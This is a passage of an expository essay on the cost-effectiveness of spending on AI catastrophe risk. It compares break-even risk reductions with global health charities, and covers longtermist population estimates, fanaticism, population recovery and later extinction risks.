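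If disempowerment halved consumption and also took away freedoms worth 0.1, h would be about 0.3, which is still too low for the programme in the worked example. Timing could lower h further, because it covers a person's whole remaining life. If humans lost control gradually over 20 years, someone with 40 years left would live the first 20 much as before, so losing 60% of the value of each later year would give an h of only 0.3. In an illustrative projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and collapse only later, so older people might experience only the gains.

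### When h is zero or negative

For comfortable dependence, h could easily be close to zero. One voter in a large democracy already has almost no influence on national policy, and people who had lost that influence would still have their families, friends and leisure.

If AI also makes people richer, h can be negative, but on Jones's assumptions even unlimited consumption only brings it down to −0.22. A loss of freedom that people value at more than 0.22 would therefore outweigh any amount of wealth. Longer lives could be worth more than wealth, since ten extra good years for someone with 40 left would alone bring h to −0.25.

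If h is −0.2, the programme in the worked example delivers 0.01 − 0.008 = 0.002 pp, because preventing disempowerment cancels most of the benefit of preventing deaths.

Whether a negative value makes sense depends on what would happen otherwise. If people would have become just as rich while staying in control, the wealth cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the loss of control. The wealth counts in favour of disempowerment only if the alternative is a world with much less AI.

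### Why the two counts diverge most here

Extinction is a disaster whether or not future generations are counted, though a much larger one if they are. Comfortable disempowerment may be a loss only if they are counted. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life never falls below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Most of that loss falls on later generations or consists of good lives that are never lived.

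A longtermist can use the same formula but replace h with k, the share of the whole future's value that disempowerment destroys. If AI systems spend nearly all available resources on things of no value, k is close to 1, however pleasant life is for the remaining humans. Suppose a $10 billion programme prevents no deaths but cuts the risk of comfortable disempowerment by 0.05 pp. With h at 0.02, that is worth as much as a 0.001 pp cut in extinction risk, a thirtieth of what a donor who counts only present people needs to break even. For a longtermist with k at 0.9, it is worth as much as a 0.045 pp cut in extinction risk. If counting future lives raises the stakes a millionfold, the benefit is about 1.5 million times the break-even level.

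The same difference explains why Redwood Research thinks its own estimate of deaths has little practical importance. According to the notes, on typical worldviews, whether a takeover kills 25% of people or 90% shouldn't change anyone's actions much, partly because the long-run future would probably be much worse in both cases. If only present people count, the death rate matters a lot. With h at 0.2, the expected loss from a takeover is 0.40 of a life per person if 25% die and 0.92 if 90% die. The donor's $10 billion then needs to cut takeover risk by 0.075 pp in the first case and 0.033 pp in the second.

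A longtermist could put k near zero, rather than near 1, if they regard AI systems as humanity's descendants and expect them to have good lives. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contrasts regarding AI systems as descendants with regarding them only as tools. The resources that AI systems take for their own ends are wasted if the systems are only tools, but using those resources can add to total welfare if the systems are descendants. If k is near zero, disempowerment might be a greater loss to the people who live through it than to the long-run future.

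## Comparing AI safety with other ways of saving present lives

An AI programme can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money, because charities can also save people alive today cheaply. A government that values preventing a death at $10 million should accept an AI programme that prevents one for $1 million. But a donor who could prevent about 180 deaths by spending the same $1 million on mosquito nets should turn the programme down.

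Two estimates have compared AI safety spending with global health charities, counting only present lives, and their results differ by a factor of about 800. Most of the gap comes from different guesses about how much it costs to lower the risk.

### Why one life has two prices

The $10 million reflects what people in a rich country would pay for safety, so it depends heavily on their income. According to Coefficient Giving, most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for one more healthy year. That is $25,000 to $500,000 for someone earning $50,000 a year, and $500 to $10,000 for someone living on $1,000 a year. About 800 million people have incomes that low, according to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

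The charity's price is the cost of preventing a death in places where cheap methods are still available. GiveWell estimates that providing a mosquito net costs about $6 and saving a life with nets costs $5,500, so it takes roughly 900 nets to prevent one death. Rich countries have few such opportunities left. Contaminated water, for example, almost never kills anyone there. 80,000 Hours reports that Britain's health service and many US agencies will pay over $30,000 for a year of healthy life, or over $1 million to save a life.

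The table shows what each price demands of a $10 billion AI programme. It ignores discounting and assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone.

| Decision-maker | Price per death | Deaths to prevent, on average | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, counting only Americans | $10 million | 1,000 | 0.0003 pp |
| Government counting everyone | $10 million | 1,000 | 0.00001 pp |
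| Donor who could buy nets | $5,500 | 1.8 million | 0.02 pp |

The donor's figure is slightly below the earlier 0.03 pp because it counts deaths instead of years of life, and the children whom nets save have more years left than the average person. An older calculation by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which a reader describes in a reply to *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, gives a similar answer. It found that £10,000 would have to cut the risk by 0.00000004 pp to match malaria nets, which is equivalent to 0.04 pp for £10 billion.

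The relevant price depends on what would otherwise happen to the money. If Congress decides against spending $10 billion on AI safety, it is unlikely to buy mosquito nets instead, whereas a philanthropist easily could.

### Lewis's estimate

Gregory Lewis wrote *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* in 2018 to test a common belief that reducing extinction risk is worthwhile only if future generations count. With single values for each input, the calculation goes like this:

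1. The world has 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left, so extinction would cost them 247 billion life-years.
2. The risk of extinction from all causes is 1% over the century, or 0.01% a year.
3. Spending $1 billion a year removes a hundredth of that risk, an assumption Lewis borrows from a model of biosecurity spending. In any one year, the risk falls from 0.01% to 0.0099%.
4. That is a one-in-a-million chance of saving 247 billion life-years, or 247,000 on average, at about $4,000 each.

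Lewis used ranges for the inputs instead of single values. His model gave about 330,000 life-years per $1 billion, and a cost per life-year between $1,500 and $26,000 with a mean of $9,200. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000 per life-year. The mean is higher because the cost per life-year is very high in cases where the money achieves little, and these cases raise the average. Lewis notes that other reasonable choices of distribution would change the result by a factor of about two.

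Lewis concludes that this is cost-effective by the standards of rich-country health care, but probably not the best option available. He adds that we should be suspicious if it did seem best, because most people who favour the cause do so for the sake of future generations, and it would be a coincidence if it were also the best way to help people alive now. But he doesn't rule out that it could be the best option for someone who thinks the risk is unusually high or easy to reduce.

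AI safety compares less favourably with rich-country health care when only one country's citizens are counted. A health service pays for its own citizens, while the figure of $9,200 per life-year is based on everyone in the world. Americans would lose about 14.6 billion of the 247 billion life-years, so counting only them raises the cost to about $156,000 per life-year. That is above the updated American medical threshold of $100,000, though well below the $611,000 that HHS uses.

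### The $375 estimate

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared several causes by their cost per present life saved, or the equivalent for animals.

| Cause | Cost per life saved or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Reducing AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
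| Mosquito nets | $4,500 |

The AI figure starts from an older estimate by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. 80,000 Hours did not make clear how long the spending would last or whether the 1% was relative or absolute. The forum post assumes 30 years of spending and a relative reduction, and uses Ord's 10% estimate of the risk. On these assumptions, $3 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and save an average of 8 million of 8 billion people, at a cost of $375 per life. If the 1% was absolute, the cost would be $37.50 per life.

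The ranking of the other catastrophes is unreliable. The published biosecurity estimate behind the pandemic row works out to about $104,000 per life. The forum post divides this by about 100 because the original was meant to be conservative, but it divides the same paper's cost for nuclear war by only 10. Dividing both by 100 would put nuclear war at $125 per life, ahead of AI.

The animal welfare row depends on the weight given to a chicken's suffering. In a later model by Rethink Priorities (2023), campaigns against battery cages do about 60 times as much good per dollar as nets under the group's own weights, but only about four times as much under much lower weights.

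The post treats causes within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other as roughly equal because the estimates are so rough. It therefore does not conclude that AI safety beats global health at saving present lives, despite the low estimated cost for AI. It argues that giving existential risk a strong priority may require caring about future people.

### Where the gap comes from

If saving a person adds 32.5 years of life, Lewis's $9,200 per life-year comes to about $299,000 per life, roughly 800 times the forum post's $375. Four differences between the two estimates explain the gap.

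| Input | Lewis | Forum post | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing 1% of the risk | $100 billion over a century | $3 billion over 30 years | 33 times |
| Risk over the century | 1% | 10% | 10 times |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Mean over ranges | Single values | 2.3 times |
| World population | 7.6 billion | 8 billion | 1.05 times |

The largest difference is the cost of removing a given share of the risk. The rates considered earlier, from 0.7% to 10% of the risk for each doubling of total spending, allow a rough check. If the world has already spent $3 billion on AI safety, another $3 billion is one doubling, so the forum post's 1% is near the low end of that range. Lewis's $100 billion would be about five doublings and remove around 3.5% of the risk even at the lowest rate, so his 1% looks too pessimistic for AI. But after $100 billion of spending, another $3 billion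 would save lives at roughly $800 to $12,500 each if the risk is 10%, so nets might or might not be cheaper.

Lewis's result depends heavily on his assumption that the $1 billion has to be spent again every year to keep the risk down. A reader who took it as a single payment that lowers the risk for the whole century got about $40 per life-year, which is cheaper than the best charities. Lewis replied that this was not what he meant, but agreed that on that reading the results would be a hundred times better. Unlike guards and monitoring, a research discovery may not need funding every year.

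The same disagreement came up in October 2025 in the comments on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*. Thornley wrote that the more optimistic of his calculations with Shulman implies a cost of about $9,000 per present life saved, roughly twice that of malaria prevention. Another commenter replied that even if cutting existential risk by 1% took $26 billion, the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, each life saved would cost only $325. That figure assumes a reduction of one full percentage point. If the reduction is 1% of a 10% risk, the cost per life is $3,250, only a little below GiveWell's range.

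Thornley's $9,000 per life matches the cost of the whole $400 billion package, not of the AI part alone. If the $10 billion for AI achieved a tenth of the package's hoped-for 0.5 percentage-point reduction in risk, it would save lives at about $2,200 each, assuming a catastrophe would kill 9 billion people.

### Ageing and the badness of death

Lewis compares one year's spending with that year's risk, which mostly avoids the problem that present people age and die. A commenter on his essay calculated that the price would rise to about $12,000 per life-year if the same spending came ten years later.

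The effect on the forum estimate is larger, because it spreads the risk over a century but counts all 8 billion people as victims. Suppose the catastrophe is equally likely in any year, and that people alive today die off steadily over the next 80 years. On average, only 40% of them would still be alive when it came, with about 27 years left each. The price would rise from $375 to about $940 per life, and from $9 to $35 per life-year. Nets would still cost more. The correction is much smaller if the catastrophe is likely within ten years.

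Views about why death is bad also affect the comparison. Both estimates assume that death is bad because of the good years the person loses, which favours saving young children. Another account, which the same discussion describes as popular among people with person-affecting views, gives less weight to an infant's death because an infant has little psychological connection to the adult it would become. This makes nets look worse, since they mainly save children under five. But it also discounts the distant years that adults would lose in a catastrophe, so it doesn't clearly favour AI safety. If Epicurus was right that death is not bad for the person who dies, neither cause does much good except by preventing suffering and grief.

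Work that lowers extinction risk often makes smaller disasters less likely too, but neither estimate includes these benefits. One reader thought counting them could raise the value of the work tenfold, but this probably applies more to pandemic defences, which also help against ordinary diseases, than to AI research.

### How reliable the alternative is

The cost of saving a life through charity is uncertain too. Trials of vitamin A supplements found that they reduced young children's risk of death by 19% on average, but GiveWell estimates a reduction of only 1% to 11% in the places it models today. It still considers the supplements highly cost-effective where the need is greatest. The range is wide, but it is at least based on trials that measured deaths.

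Some donors will accept a lower average return for more confidence that their money does good. Rethink Priorities modelled this tradeoff for a range of hypothetical $100 million projects, counting people over the next 120 to 180 years. Some projects, if they had any effect, had a 45% chance of raising the risk they were meant to reduce. For a donor even slightly averse to making no difference or doing harm, those projects were worse than doing nothing, while malaria nets kept most of their value.

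The cost of saving a life by other means may also rise with the size of the donation. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). At $1 billion a year, a $10 billion programme equals ten years of its grants. A government or very large foundation giving $10 billion at once therefore probably can't count on today's cost per life saved, though someone giving $10,000 can.

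### Both estimates with current prices and a higher risk

The next table gives both estimates per life-year and compares them with current charity prices. The right-hand column replaces the original risk with 25%. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave this probability for an AI catastrophe this century, as one of its members pointed out under Hazem's post. This is a high estimate, and the calculation treats every such catastrophe as extinction. The forum post's prices assume 40 remaining years per person.

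| Estimate | Original risk | 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, mean | $9,200 (at 1%) | $370 |
| Lewis, single values | $4,000 (at 1%) | $160 |
| Forum post | $9 (at 10%) | $4 |
| GiveWell's charities | $65 to $100 | $65 to $100 |

Even with a 25% risk, Lewis's mean is nearly four times the highest charity price. But people who think the risk is that large rarely expect it to be spread evenly over a century. If all of it fell within the next 20 years, each year's risk would be five times higher, and the mean would drop to about $74, which is within the range of the charities' prices.

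A high risk also makes the charities less valuable, because some of the children they save would die in the catastrophe. Hazem also argues that if AI goes well, it will soon end poverty and disease, so a child saved by a donation would have survived anyway. But this doesn't apply to a child who would have died of malaria before the AI arrived. If we count only the effect of the catastrophe, a 25% risk raises the charities' price by at most a third, to about $133.

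On the forum post's assumptions, AI safety meets Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 per life-year whenever the risk over the century is above about 1%. With Lewis's mean, the risk must be above 92%, if it is spread evenly. The superforecasters whom Hazem cites put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is too low on either set of assumptions. The domain experts' 3% and the AI researchers' median of 5% are high enough on the forum post's assumptions but far too low on Lewis's. For a donor who shares the researchers' view and counts only present lives, AI safety can be well worth funding, but whether it beats mosquito nets depends mainly on whether removing a hundredth of the risk costs closer to $3 billion or $100 billion.

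## Counting every future generation

The cost of reducing the risk matters much less if everyone who might be born later counts too, because extinction would prevent all of them from living.

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. If only people alive today count, the bigger difference is between peace and the first war, which would kill about 8.1 billion of today's 8.2 billion people. Killing everyone would add another 82 million deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, quote his reason, which is that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors of the first war rebuild,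 almost all of human history is still to come.

### Estimates of the number of future people

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars. He supposes that about 10 billion people could live around an average star, which makes 10²³ people at any one time. The number is far larger if computers can run conscious minds. Bostrom estimates that one star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. He uses these figures to calculate how many potential lives would be lost by delaying the settlement of space, but concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should care much more about existential risk than about delay.

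In a 2013 paper, Bostrom also gave a conservative case that needs neither space travel nor conscious computers. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, they will live 10¹⁸ life-years between them, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is a reduction of 10⁻⁸, and

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸,

so it is worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

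*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) applied this reasoning to preventing asteroid impacts large enough to end humanity. It estimated the cost-effectiveness of doing so, counting all future human lives as the benefit. *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* (Newberry, 2021) updated the estimate with newer data on the risk of impacts.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses Newberry's asteroid figures and adds estimates for pandemics and AI. Its main estimate of the expected number of future people is 10²⁴. It also gives a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate assumes no chance of space settlement or conscious computers, and 10 billion lives per century for a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species.

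The main estimate is so high because the largest possible futures account for most of the average. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the Milky Way could hold 10³⁶ human lives over its history. Even a 0.01% chance of that future adds 10³² lives to the expected number.

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. On these assumptions, the $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, and each $100 lowers it by at least 10⁻¹². The table multiplies such reductions by the three population estimates and compares the results with mosquito nets, for which they count only near-term benefits.

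| Lives saved per $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Mosquito nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI spending beats nets, and the AI row has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. But AI spending still wins by a wide margin under Lewis's much more pessimistic assumptions, which made nets the better way to save present lives. Those assumptions imply that $100 lowers extinction risk by 10⁻¹³. With 10¹⁴ future people, that reduction is worth ten lives, or 400 times as many as $100 spent on nets would save.

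### The new break-even for $10 billion

The donor in the earlier example could buy 100 million life-years from health charities for $10 billion. On Bostrom's conservative case, extinction would destroy 10¹⁸ life-years, so the AI programme breaks even at a reduction of

10⁸ / 10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion. This is about three million times lower than the 0.03 pp needed when only present people count. If the baseline risk is 5%, the programme has to remove only two billionths of it.

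| Who counts | Life-years at stake | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 1 in 3,300 |
| 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100 million |
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom's conservative case) | 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 1 in a trillion |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

All the rows for future people assume lives of a hundred years.

The formula also gives absurd results in the other direction. If the programme lowered the risk by 0.03 pp, it would save 3 × 10¹⁴ life-years in Bostrom's conservative case. At $100 each, they would be worth $30 quadrillion, about 60 times the world's total wealth. The dollar figure means little, because no charity could provide that many life-years at that price, but it shows why critics say the argument would require too much of citizens.

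### What the result assumes

Lowering the break-even figure from 0.03 pp to one in ten billion requires the total view, on which adding good lives makes the world better. It also requires assuming that future lives will be good on average, that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, that humanity will last a very long time if it survives AI, and that the best choice is the one with the highest expected value.

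If future lives are bad on average, preventing extinction makes things worse. Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that they will be good, because most people think present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably provide at least decent conditions. Those who expect vast future suffering disagree.

The assumption about timing rules out pure time preference, giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. It still allows discounting money on the grounds that later generations will be richer. Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, a constant population of one billion lasting forever would count for only 100 billion life-years, fewer than people alive today have left. Almost all philosophers favour a rate of zero. Economists are more divided, with 38% favouring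 zero in one survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite.

Long survival is the hardest assumption to check. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, infer from our species' 200,000 years of survival that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. At exactly that risk, humanity would last another 87,000 years on average. With a billion people alive at a time, the $10 billion programme would then break even at about 1 in 870,000. To last a billion years on average, humanity needs a total risk of about one in a billion a year, including the risk from its own weapons and technology. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that dangers after this century make surviving it worth far less than these calculations imply.

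### If creating people is not a benefit

Beckstead, Singer and Wage describe the person-affecting objection, which holds that bringing someone into existence cannot benefit them. If no future people count, the break-even goes back to about 0.03 percentage points.

Bostrom accepted in his 2003 paper that this makes a large difference. On a person-affecting view, extinction would have taken about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, which he considered a loss on roughly the same scale as world poverty and disease. But he also argued that there was at least a 1% chance that some of those people would live to see space settled, because technology might halt ageing. A 1% chance of living a billion years is worth ten million years on average, or 250,000 times the 40 years. The stakes could then be astronomical even when counting only people already alive, although this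 result again depends on a small chance of an enormous benefit.

Greaves and MacAskill agree that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about creating people. But they reply that AI could take over, or help a dictator entrench his rule for ever, without reducing the number of conscious beings in the future. A vast population of humans or conscious AI systems might exist either way, and safety work could make their lives better. As Southan (2022) explains in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, this argument avoids the question of whether adding good lives is good in itself.

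The answer doesn't work for every person-affecting view. Preventing an AI takeover would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations entirely different people would be born. Nobody born after that point in the bad future would have been better off in the good one, because they would not have existed in it. Strict versions of the view therefore treat the two futures as impossible to compare, and Greaves and MacAskill reject those versions as implausible. They think more plausible versions match each person in one future with a counterpart in the other and count the difference in welfare.

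For someone who accepts the matching, the break-even probability remains negligible. Suppose that only a tenth of the catastrophes the programme might prevent would leave a large population, and that its members would lose half the value of their lives. On Bostrom's conservative case, the break-even probability then rises twentyfold, to one in 500 million. Someone who rejects the matching does not count people not yet born, so the programme has to be justified by the present lives it might save.

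### Whether the effects last

A donor who accepts the total view might still doubt that money spent now will make any difference in a million years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether, as we look further ahead, our ability to predict the effects of our actions declines faster than the potential value of the future grows. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and he counts only the benefits after that.

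His estimate of the research's effect is deliberately pessimistic. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on survival for a thousand years, it could raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. That effort would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work. The $1 million buys 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so its share of the improvement is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about AI spending implies an effect 500,000 times larger.

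The expected benefit also shrinks over time, because later events could make it irrelevant whether humanity survived the first thousand years. Another catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or a new intelligent species might arise if humanity had died out. Tarsney assumes such events occur at a constant yearly rate, r, so the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

If humanity stays on Earth, the expected benefit is

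p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, which is approximately p × v / r.

Here p is the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ improvement and v is 6 billion years of healthy life per year, roughly what Tarsney thinks humanity produces today. Their product is 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year the effect lasts. To match the 10,000 years from public health, the effect has to last about 83 million years on average, which requires r to be below about 1.2 in 100 million.

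Space settlement makes the threshold much easier to meet. Tarsney supposes that people spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million living around an average star. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, so over part of the range of r, dividing r by 10 multiplies the benefit by 10,000. On these assumptions, the research is worth more than the public health programmes if r is below 0.000135, or about 1 in 7,400 a year. The table shows the value of the research as a multiple of that of the public health programmes.

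| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The Earth-bound results depend heavily on the pessimistic estimate of p. If AI spending had the effect that Greaves and MacAskill assume, the research would beat public health on Earth whenever r was below about 0.6% a year.

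Nobody knows r, so Tarsney averages over the possibilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower are enough to make the research 47 times as valuable as public health. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers use whole stars to power computers running happy minds raises the multiple to more than 100 billion. One of the paper's reviewers thought the probability of that last scenario might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would eliminate its effect. Tarsney considers such certainty overconfident but doesn't think he can prove it wrong.

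### Refusing to act on tiny probabilities

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust if we maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. Philosophers call a willingness to act on such probabilities fanaticism. In the 47-fold example, the $1 million has a 2 × 10⁻²⁰ chance (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ multiplied by one in a million) of bringing about one of the futures that make it worthwhile. Tarsney thinks the chance could be one in 100 million or higher with more optimistic assumptions.

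A donor who rejects fanaticism might ignore any outcome with a probability below, say, one in a million. For this donor, the break-even probability of the $10 billion programme cannot be lower than one in a million (0.0001 pp), whereas it is one in ten billion for someone who maximises expected value. Counting future generations would therefore lower the donor's break-even probability by a factor of at most 300, rather than three million.

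Even that assumes the long future is certain to follow. If humanity has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a billion years after surviving AI, the programme must lower the risk by 0.1 pp to have a one-in-a-million chance of securing that future. This is more than the 0.03 pp it needs for present lives alone, so the distant future would add nothing to the case. The donor could still count the next few centuries, which humanity is much more likely to survive.

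Cut-offs of this kind have an awkward consequence for small donations. If spending $10 billion has a 1-in-3,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe, each $1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 33 billion. If ten million people gave $1,000 each, every donor would have to ignore the chance that their own gift helps, even though the programme's overall chance of success is too high to ignore.

Tarsney's own alternative has no fixed cut-off. It lets people ignore small probabilities in some cases. The more uncertain they already are about how much good and bad the rest of the world contains, the fewer such cases there are. He thinks this uncertainty is probably large enough that people must prioritize existential risk whenever doing so has the highest expected value, though he regards cases like his $1 million example as borderline.

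### Whether population recovers after a catastrophe

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the first war eventually rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden test this assumption against standard models of how many children people have.

The assumption holds in the Malthusian model, in which land and other natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe, each survivor has more resources and can support more children, so the population grows back to the old limit. Alexandrie and Eden note that economists consider this model a poor description of modern societies, where people have had fewer children as they have become richer.

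If social norms determine family size instead, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. A catastrophe that kills half of humanity then leaves every later generation half as large. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use to study modern birth rates, a shortage of workers raises wages. Higher wages make children easier to afford, but parents also lose more income when they take time off work to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the second effect is stronger when more than about 13% of people die, and the population ends up proportionally smaller than it was just after the catastrophe.

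Parfit's conclusion reverses if a catastrophe permanently shrinks every future generation by the same proportion as the current one. A war that kills 99% of people would then prevent 99% of future lives, and killing the survivors would prevent only the remaining 1%. An AI catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would prevent about 60% of all future lives, so averting it would be worth more than half as much as averting extinction.

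Alexandrie and Eden infer that a longtermist's money could do as much good against some smaller catastrophes as against extinction. They assume that governments divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each danger does the same amount of good for present people. This assumption is doubtful for AI if, as Shulman and Thornley believe, governments spend too little on reducing its risks even counting only present people.

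The same models change the estimated value of mosquito nets, because saving a life today can also permanently raise the population. Alexandrie and Eden consider a programme that saves a life for $5,000 and adds $40,000 of capital, the world average per person, to keep income per person the same. In the Barro-Becker model, the population then stays larger. Using Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ future people, they find that $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion lives, over 1,000 times as many as the same amount spent on reducing pandemic risk. They do not compare this with spending on AI risk, for which Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a trillion lives is still almost four times higher.

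This alternative greatly raises the break-even for the $10 billion programme. At $45,000 per person, $10 billion permanently increases the population by about 0.003%, so the AI programme has to reduce extinction risk by about 0.003 pp to do as much good. The size of the future makes no difference, because it multiplies the benefits of both equally. If social norms fix family size, the nets need no extra capital, and the break-even is about 0.025 pp, almost the same as when only present people count.

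Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their estimate literally, because it assumes that today's patterns of family life will continue indefinitely. The estimate also combines two incompatible assumptions about the future. The figure of 10²⁴ people comes from estimates of how many lives planets and stars could support, which assume that resources limit population. But if resources do limit population, the population recovers and the lasting benefit of the nets disappears.

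But a donor who maximises expected value can't dismiss the possibility that population losses are permanent. If there is a 1% chance that social norms fix family size for ever, and the number of future people is the same either way, the AI programme has to lower extinction risk by about 1 in 400,000 to match nets, which is 25,000 times the one-in-ten-billion threshold. The threshold falls again if many more people live in the futures where resources limit the population, as the estimates for space settlement imply.

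## How later extinction risks reduce the value of surviving this century

The one-in-ten-billion threshold from Bostrom's conservative case is based on humanity lasting another billion years if AI doesn't destroy it. But other dangers will remain, and new ones will probably appear. If one of them would end humanity a few centuries from now, preventing an AI catastrophe adds only those few centuries to its future.

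Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines how later extinction risks affect the value of surviving this century. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, the $10 billion programme has to lower this century's risk by about 0.002 percentage points to break even. That is a fifteenth of the reduction needed when only people alive today count, but 200,000 times the reduction needed in Bostrom's case. The value of surviving this century becomes astronomical again if the risk later falls steeply and stays low, so the dispute is largely about how likely that is.

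### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which he first extended in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). In its simplest form, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same probability of extinction, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

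v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20%, this is 0.8/0.2, or four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is 999 centuries' worth.

Now suppose a programme lowers the risk in this century only. If humanity survives the century, it gains v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which add up to v/r. An absolute cut of f is therefore worth

f × v/r.

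A relative cut of f is an absolute cut of f × r, so it is worth

f × r × v/r = fv.

If every century has the same extinction risk and the same value, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk prevents extinction ten times as often as halving a 2% risk, but the future it saves is on average only a tenth as long. Both reductions are therefore worth half a century, and removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

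Advocates of safety work often stress how high the risk is. Ord puts the existential risk by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate at a 2008 Oxford conference was a 19% chance of extinction. In this model, if the risk is high in every century, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is no more valuable, and cutting it by a given number of percentage points is less valuable.

### The new break-even for the $10 billion programme

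Ten billion people living for a hundred years make a century worth 10¹² life-years. At a risk of 20%, surviving this one is worth five centuries, or 5 × 10¹² life-years. People alive today have about 3.3 × 10¹¹ left, so counting everyone raises the stakes about 15 times, compared with three million times in Bostrom's case. The donor could still buy 10⁸ life-years from health charities, which makes the break-even reduction

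10⁸ / (5 × 10¹²) = 0.00002, or 0.002 pp.

This result depends on the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20% in this century but 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000 centuries, the same as if this century's risk were also 0.1%.

| Risk in each later century | Value of surviving this one | Compared with present lives alone | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 15 times | 1 in 50,000 |
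| 1% | 100 centuries | 300 times | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 3,000 times | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 30,000 times | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million centuries | 3 million times | 1 in 10 billion |

Ord estimates the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 0.01% a century. Reaching the bottom row would therefore require humanity to eliminate the dangers it creates and about 99% of the natural risk.

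### If later centuries are worth more

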